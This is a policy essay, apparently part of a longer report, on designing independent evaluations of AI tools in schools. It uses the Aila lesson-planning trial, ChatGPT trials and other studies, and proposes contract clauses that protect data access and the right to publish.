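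In *Test and Learn*, another new annex to the Magenta Book, Voisey, Crabolu and colleagues (2026) give officials a model for testing a programme before its final evaluation. They ask teams to agree on decision criteria before testing, document each change and keep exploratory work separate from that evaluation. Their example is Building Choices, a programme to reduce reoffending. The prison and probation service first tried it at three prisons and in two probation regions to find out whether the screening tool picked the right people and whether the group sizes worked. It then moved on to a randomised trial of the more settled version.

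An AI pilot could follow the same two stages. While exploring, a team could change the prompts, the users and even the purpose of the tool. It would only have to list the pilot publicly when it starts and publish a page about what happened when it ends. Before running the test that will support a purchase, the team would fix the version of the tool and register its plan. It could still look for unexpected patterns in the test data, as long as it labelled them exploratory.

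Limited evidence contradicts some researchers' worry that registration discourages original work. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as more rigorous and found no difference in novelty or creativity.

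The two-stage approach could fail if a sponsor keeps calling a project exploratory while adding users, until the pilot has become the roll-out. GO Lab's *Evaluating government that learns*, by an Oxford team evaluating a British test-and-learn programme, acknowledges that learning is hard to tell from drift, and warns against treating adaptation itself as evidence of success. So the sponsor's description shouldn't decide when registration begins. A limit on spending or on the number of users would be harder to evade. With a limit of 5,000 users, for example, the NHS would have had to register its 30,000-person Copilot trial.

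The education ministry could spend the first half of 2027 trying out the tool in six schools. Teachers there would find out which kinds of homework it marks badly, the vendor would rewrite the prompt, and the ministry would practise the monthly re-marking. The ministry would then register the trial and draw lots among other schools. It would exclude the first six from the results because the vendor had adjusted the tool to suit them.

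## Independent evaluators and the right to publish

A registered plan commits the people running a pilot to an outcome, but they may still have a stake in the result. The education ministry could register its trial of the marking tool and then leave the analysis to the officials who had championed it. Five questions show how independent an evaluation is:

- Who pays for it?
- Who chooses the evaluator?
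- Who holds the data?
- Who analyses the data?
- Who can block or delay publication?

The answers for three evaluations differ a lot. The third is a trial of Aila, a lesson-planning assistant for teachers in England:

| | Redbox | Gemini in Sierra Leone | Aila |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who built the tool | Department for Business and Trade | Google | Oak National Academy |
| Who paid | The department | Google's charitable arm and the Gates Foundation | Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) |
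| Who chose the evaluator | The department | Google and Fab AI worked as partners | EEF |
| Who held the data | The department | Google had the chat logs, an outside firm scored the tests | The evaluator had the diaries, Oak had the usage logs |
| Who analysed the data | The department | Fab AI and Google | National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) |
| Who published | The department | Google and Fab AI | EEF |

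For Redbox, the answer to every question is the department, which had no product to sell. But officials who have spent public money on a tool and told ministers it works have reasons to want a good result, much as a vendor does. The Department for Work and Pensions was in the same position with its fraud model.

Outside funding doesn't guarantee an independent evaluation. EEF's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend* describes a 2027 trial, which EEF is funding in English colleges, to test whether short guidance on Copilot cuts lesson-planning time. The Behavioural Insights Team, a research organisation, wrote the guidance and will also run and evaluate the trial. It has no obvious stake in Microsoft's licence sales, but it presumably wants its own guidance to work. Giving the analysis to a second organisation would solve most of this problem cheaply.

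### The trial of Aila

Oak National Academy, a government-backed body that provides free teaching materials, launched an AI assistant called Aila in September 2024. Aila drafts lesson plans and resources, which the teacher then adapts. At the launch, Oak said that research with about 60 teachers had found that Aila saved around three and a half hours a week, according to Booth in *Meet Aila, Oak Academy’s new AI assistant*.

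EEF then commissioned NFER, a research organisation, to run a randomised trial. The launch notice, EEF's *New trial will find out if Oak’s AI-powered lesson planning tool can*, set a target of about 450 teachers in 86 primary schools. NFER ended up with 464 teachers in 108 schools. The extra schools should have made the estimate more precise.

NFER randomly assigned the schools to two groups at the end of September 2025, after the teachers, who taught children aged 7 to 11, had completed a baseline survey. It asked teachers in one group to use Aila as much or as little as they liked for ten weeks, and teachers in the other group not to use it during that time. All the teachers recorded their preparation time in a weekly diary. An independent panel judged a sample of their lesson resources without knowing who had used Aila.

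EEF published the results on 6 October 2026, and the education magazine Tes reported them the same day in *Oak’s AI tool cuts planning time but mixed views on effectiveness* (2026). Teachers in the Aila group spent about 2 hours 30 minutes a week preparing lessons, compared with 3 hours 19 minutes in the other group, a saving of 49 minutes, or about a quarter. The panel found the Aila group's resources no worse than the other group's. EEF gave the trial a "high" security rating, its measure of confidence in a finding.

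The saving of three and a half hours that Oak reported at the launch is more than the total time the comparison teachers spent preparing lessons. The 60 teachers may have had more to prepare, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a school that planned its staffing around the reported saving would probably have been disappointed.

Teachers were also less keen on Aila than the headline suggests. EEF's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* reports that 81% of the Aila group tried it at least once, but they used it for only about 7% of lessons in an average week. Use declined over the ten weeks. Many preferred other AI tools, and fewer than one in five thought Aila had meaningfully changed their teaching or planning.

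#### A large saving from few lessons

It is hard to see how Aila could cut preparation time by a quarter when teachers used it for 7% of lessons. If every lesson took equally long to prepare, those lessons would account for about 14 of the comparison group's 199 minutes, so Aila could not have saved 49 minutes even if it had eliminated their preparation entirely.

Hills and Henkel (2026) write in *Can AI give teachers their Sunday nights back?* that the entire saving came from those 7% of lessons. For that to be true, those lessons would normally have to take at least three and a half times as long to prepare as the average lesson. They might, because Aila is meant for planning from scratch, which is slow, and a teacher may have reused one plan across several lessons. But two features of the study's design could also have enlarged the gap.

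The first problem is that teachers recorded their own hours in a diary and knew which group they were in. Someone who has agreed to test a time-saving tool may round her hours down, and an independent evaluator is as exposed to this bias as any other.

The other is the ban on Oak's website. In *Lesson planning using AI lesson assistant, Aila*, its information sheet for schools, NFER asked both groups not to take new materials from the site, to isolate Aila's effect. But Aila draws on Oak's library, so the Aila group could still get some of Oak's content while the comparison group could not. Some of the 49 minutes may therefore come from having Oak's lessons at all, which any teacher can download free without AI. This problem is smaller because teachers could reuse anything they had downloaded before July 2025.

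NFER also recruited only teachers who planned to create at least some resources from scratch. Teachers at a school that buys a complete set of ready-made lessons would probably save less time.

The trial is still good evidence that Aila saved some time, but it is weaker evidence that the saving was as large as 49 minutes. Both groups could use ChatGPT and other AI tools, so the comparison was demanding and close to the choice that schools now face.

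#### Who could see the usage data

NFER needed Oak's logs of how teachers used Aila. Under NFER's privacy notice, *Lesson planning using AI lesson assistant, Aila* (2025), NFER would give Oak the teachers' names, email addresses and groups. Oak would then find their accounts, remove the names and return a record of each lesson that was not linked to a teacher or school.

NFER scheduled the exchange for March 2026, three months after the ten weeks ended. The delay was sensible, because a developer that knows who is in a trial can give those users better support. But NFER had to trust Oak to extract the right records, and could not check a teacher's diary against her log. The headline result comes from the diaries, not the logs. In a trial where usage data are the main outcome, the same arrangement would leave the developer in control of the result.

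In the notice, NFER also commits to placing the diaries and survey answers in a secure archive at the Office for National Statistics, where approved researchers can reanalyse them. The Sierra Leone trial has no equivalent so far.

### The earlier ChatGPT trial

EEF and NFER had already tested ChatGPT for lesson planning, with results published in December 2024. EEF's *Could using ChatGPT and guide cut teachers’ planning time?* describes a trial of 259 science teachers in 68 secondary schools, 34 of which were randomly assigned to use ChatGPT with a short guide.

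EEF's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* found that teachers who used ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing lessons for the youngest secondary classes, 25.3 minutes (31%) less than the comparison group's 81.5 minutes. A panel that didn't know which resources came from ChatGPT users saw no loss of quality.

The 31% for ChatGPT and the 24% for Aila don't show that ChatGPT is better, because the two trials made different comparisons. In the ChatGPT trial, NFER asked the comparison teachers to avoid generative AI, so the 31% is the gain from having AI rather than none. The 24% is the gain from adding Aila to whatever teachers were already using. The ChatGPT result also concerns older models and covers only part of a science teacher's timetable.

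The size of the saving is also a little puzzling. Tes reported that teachers used ChatGPT for about a third of the lessons, usually to plan a single activity. A third of 81.5 minutes is 27 minutes, so if those lessons took an average time to prepare, ChatGPT would have had to remove nearly all of that time. Teachers may have used it for the lessons that take longest to prepare.

The funding was less independent than for Aila. The Hg Foundation, a charity, co-funded the trial and also paid for the guide, which the consultancy Bain & Company wrote. NFER still did the evaluation, so I consider this a minor weakness.

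### What happens to pupils

Neither trial measured whether pupils learned more or less. A panel can judge a worksheet, but it can't tell whether the teacher would have taught the lesson better if she had written the worksheet herself.

A trial in a chain of Turkish private schools suggests that this gap matters. In spring 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania randomly chose some of 193 teachers to receive a ChatGPT-based assistant adapted to the national curriculum. After ten weeks, these teachers' pupils found lessons less interesting, enjoyable and important than other pupils did (Barshay, 2026, *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*). The drop in motivation was modest. Average exam results did not change, but results fell for the pupils of teachers whose classes already had lower marks.

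The last finding concerns a subgroup, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The researchers did not observe lessons or examine the AI-generated materials, so they could not say why motivation fell. Still, the Aila trial found the largest benefits among new teachers and those less sure of their subject. Such teachers are not necessarily weak ones like those in the Turkish study, but the two groups probably overlap. Before urging these teachers to use AI, a ministry would want to know how their pupils fare.

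### Stanford's reviews, with and without AI at the test

Researchers at Stanford SCALE tried to collect all the evidence on AI in schools for a March 2026 review. They found 818 relevant papers, 20 of which gave strong evidence of cause and effect. None of the 20 tested a tool for pupils in an American school.

Walker, Fesler and colleagues describe how the November update reached its total of 52. Of 868 newly added papers, 201 were randomised trials or similar studies. An AI model screened these and passed 97 to human reviewers, who accepted 32. Most of the new studies took place in universities, and only 12 of the 52 papers are about tools for teachers.

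The most useful result for anyone designing a pilot is that the measured effect of AI depends on whether pupils have it during the test. The March review found that AI improved students' work in maths practice, programming and writing while they could use it, but results were mixed when researchers took it away.

A randomised trial of maths practice in Turkish high schools makes the difference plain. Barnard, Fesler and Loeb, in *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, summarise it:

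| | Practice problems, with AI | Closed-book exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | Better than pupils with no AI | Worse |
| Tutoring version that gives hints | Better than pupils with no AI | No different |

A vendor that tested pupils on its own platform, with the assistant switched on, could truthfully report higher scores for both versions. The exam shows that neither version helped pupils learn more maths, and that the ordinary chatbot harmed their learning.

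The newer studies are more mixed. In two of them, American college students who used general chatbots to learn unfamiliar material did better on later tests without AI. Walker and colleagues think this may be because these students used AI to understand the material, while others used it to produce answers. One study of essay writing fits this idea. Students who mainly had AI draft their essays wrote better ones at the time but lost the advantage on a later essay written alone. That analysis was exploratory, though, and the students chose how to use the tool. Some gains lasted three days to a week, and nobody yet knows whether they last a school year.

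A study can meet Stanford's standard without being independent, because the standard concerns the study's design. The 52 papers on the list include Google's Sierra Leone trial and the first Eedi trial, which both qualify because they were randomised. A buyer who picks a product from the list still has to check who ran the study.

### Supplying independent trials at scale

Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom* argues that American school districts are buying AI tools with almost no way to find out whether they work. Commissioning one trial at a time, as EEF does, gives strong independence but is slow. EEF opened recruitment for the Aila trial in May 2025 and published seventeen months later.

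A testbed could shorten the time it takes to set up a trial. It is a standing group of schools that have already agreed to try products, with consent forms and data agreements in place. One is planned for education technology in England. Recruiting schools and drawing lots took about five months in the Aila trial, but might take weeks with a testbed. A network of volunteer districts would work in much the same way.

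However, schools willing to host repeated trials are unlikely to be typical, and they may become unusually good at introducing software. A testbed also isn't independent if vendors pay to enter, choose the outcomes and approve the reports. It would be safer for buyers to choose the products and for the testbed's operator to assign the evaluators.

Universities could also evaluate products for a fee, but a university that depends on repeat business has a reason to report favourably. Vendors could instead pay into a common fund whose administrators choose the evaluator, so that no vendor can reward a favourable report with more work.

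The cheapest option is to require sign-off by a department's head of evaluation, who doesn't report to the team running the pilot. This person would approve the plan and check that the summary matches the findings. A careful check might have caught that the summary of the Business and Trade evaluation of Copilot was firmer about productivity than the findings were. Sign-off is much weaker protection against delayed publication, unless the head of evaluation can also publish without a minister's permission.

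### Contract terms

An evaluator can have a good plan and outside funding and still depend on the vendor for data, or on a licence that forbids publication. The buyer has to deal with this in the contract for the pilot, before anyone knows the results. For the marking tool, the clauses might read:

| Subject | Specimen clause | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Each week, the vendor gives the evaluator complete usage records, with a code number for each teacher instead of a name. | The vendor deciding afterwards who counts as a user |
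| Publication | The evaluator may publish all results without permission from the vendor or the ministry, even if the pilot stops early. | Either of them burying a bad result |
| Review | The vendor and the ministry have 30 days to point out factual errors, personal data and trade secrets. The evaluator decides what to change. | Endless requests for revision |
| Benchmarking | The ministry and the evaluator may compare the tool with other products and publish the results, naming the versions tested. | A licence that bans published comparisons |

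The evaluator would fix the weakness in the Aila arrangement by giving each teacher a code number at the start. It could then match the logs to the diaries without showing the vendor the diaries or receiving names from the vendor. In a small school, a pattern of lessons might still identify someone, so the evaluator should keep the records in a secure system.

The review period needs a fixed end because reviewers could otherwise easily use it to delay publication. If no comments arrive within the 30 days, the evaluator publishes. A vendor that disagrees with the findings can have its reply printed alongside them, which is fairer to readers than letting it negotiate the wording in private.

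The ban on licence terms that forbid benchmarking matters even if the ministry has no plans to compare products. Another buyer may want to run the marking tool and a rival on the same homework, and a vendor's standard licence could forbid that buyer to publish the scores. Vendors have a fair complaint about careless benchmarks, such as those that use last year's version or the wrong settings. Requiring the evaluator to name the version and publish the method addresses most of that complaint.

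### Cost, delay and trade secrets

EEF lists a grant of £433,589 for the Aila project, about £930 per teacher. Spending the full grant amount on an evaluation would not make sense for a school buying a £500 subscription, but it is small for a national purchase, at less than 0.4% of the roughly £120 million estimated for the NHS Copilot contract.

Testing products together costs less because they can share a comparison group. Three separate trials need six groups of schools, three with a tool and three without. One trial of all three products needs four groups, and about a third fewer schools for similar precision. The trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested two AI scribes this way.

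Delay is a more serious objection. The Aila results came out about ten months after the trial ended, twice as long as Google took in Sierra Leone. Oak's chief executive, John Roberts, discussed with Hills and Henkel why rigorous evidence lags behind the technology. NFER chose part of the delay in the Aila trial by scheduling a follow-up survey for March 2026 and the analysis for the summer. An evaluator could publish the primary outcome first, in a few pages, and add the follow-up and interviews later. The press might report only the early number, but buyers would have it while the product still resembles the one in the trial.

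Vendors may ask for more secrecy than they need to protect their trade secrets. An evaluator needs to know what the tool produced, who used it and how often it was wrong, and can usually do without the model's code or training data. Publishing that a tool marks 6% of homework wrongly doesn't help a rival copy it. If the evaluator finds a security flaw, the vendor should get time to fix it before the details are published, but the rest of the report needn't wait.

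Some vendors will refuse these terms or charge more. A single school can't do much about that, since most companies would rather lose one small customer than rewrite a licence. A ministry could put the clauses into the standard contract for all state schools, so a vendor who refused them couldn't sell to any of them.
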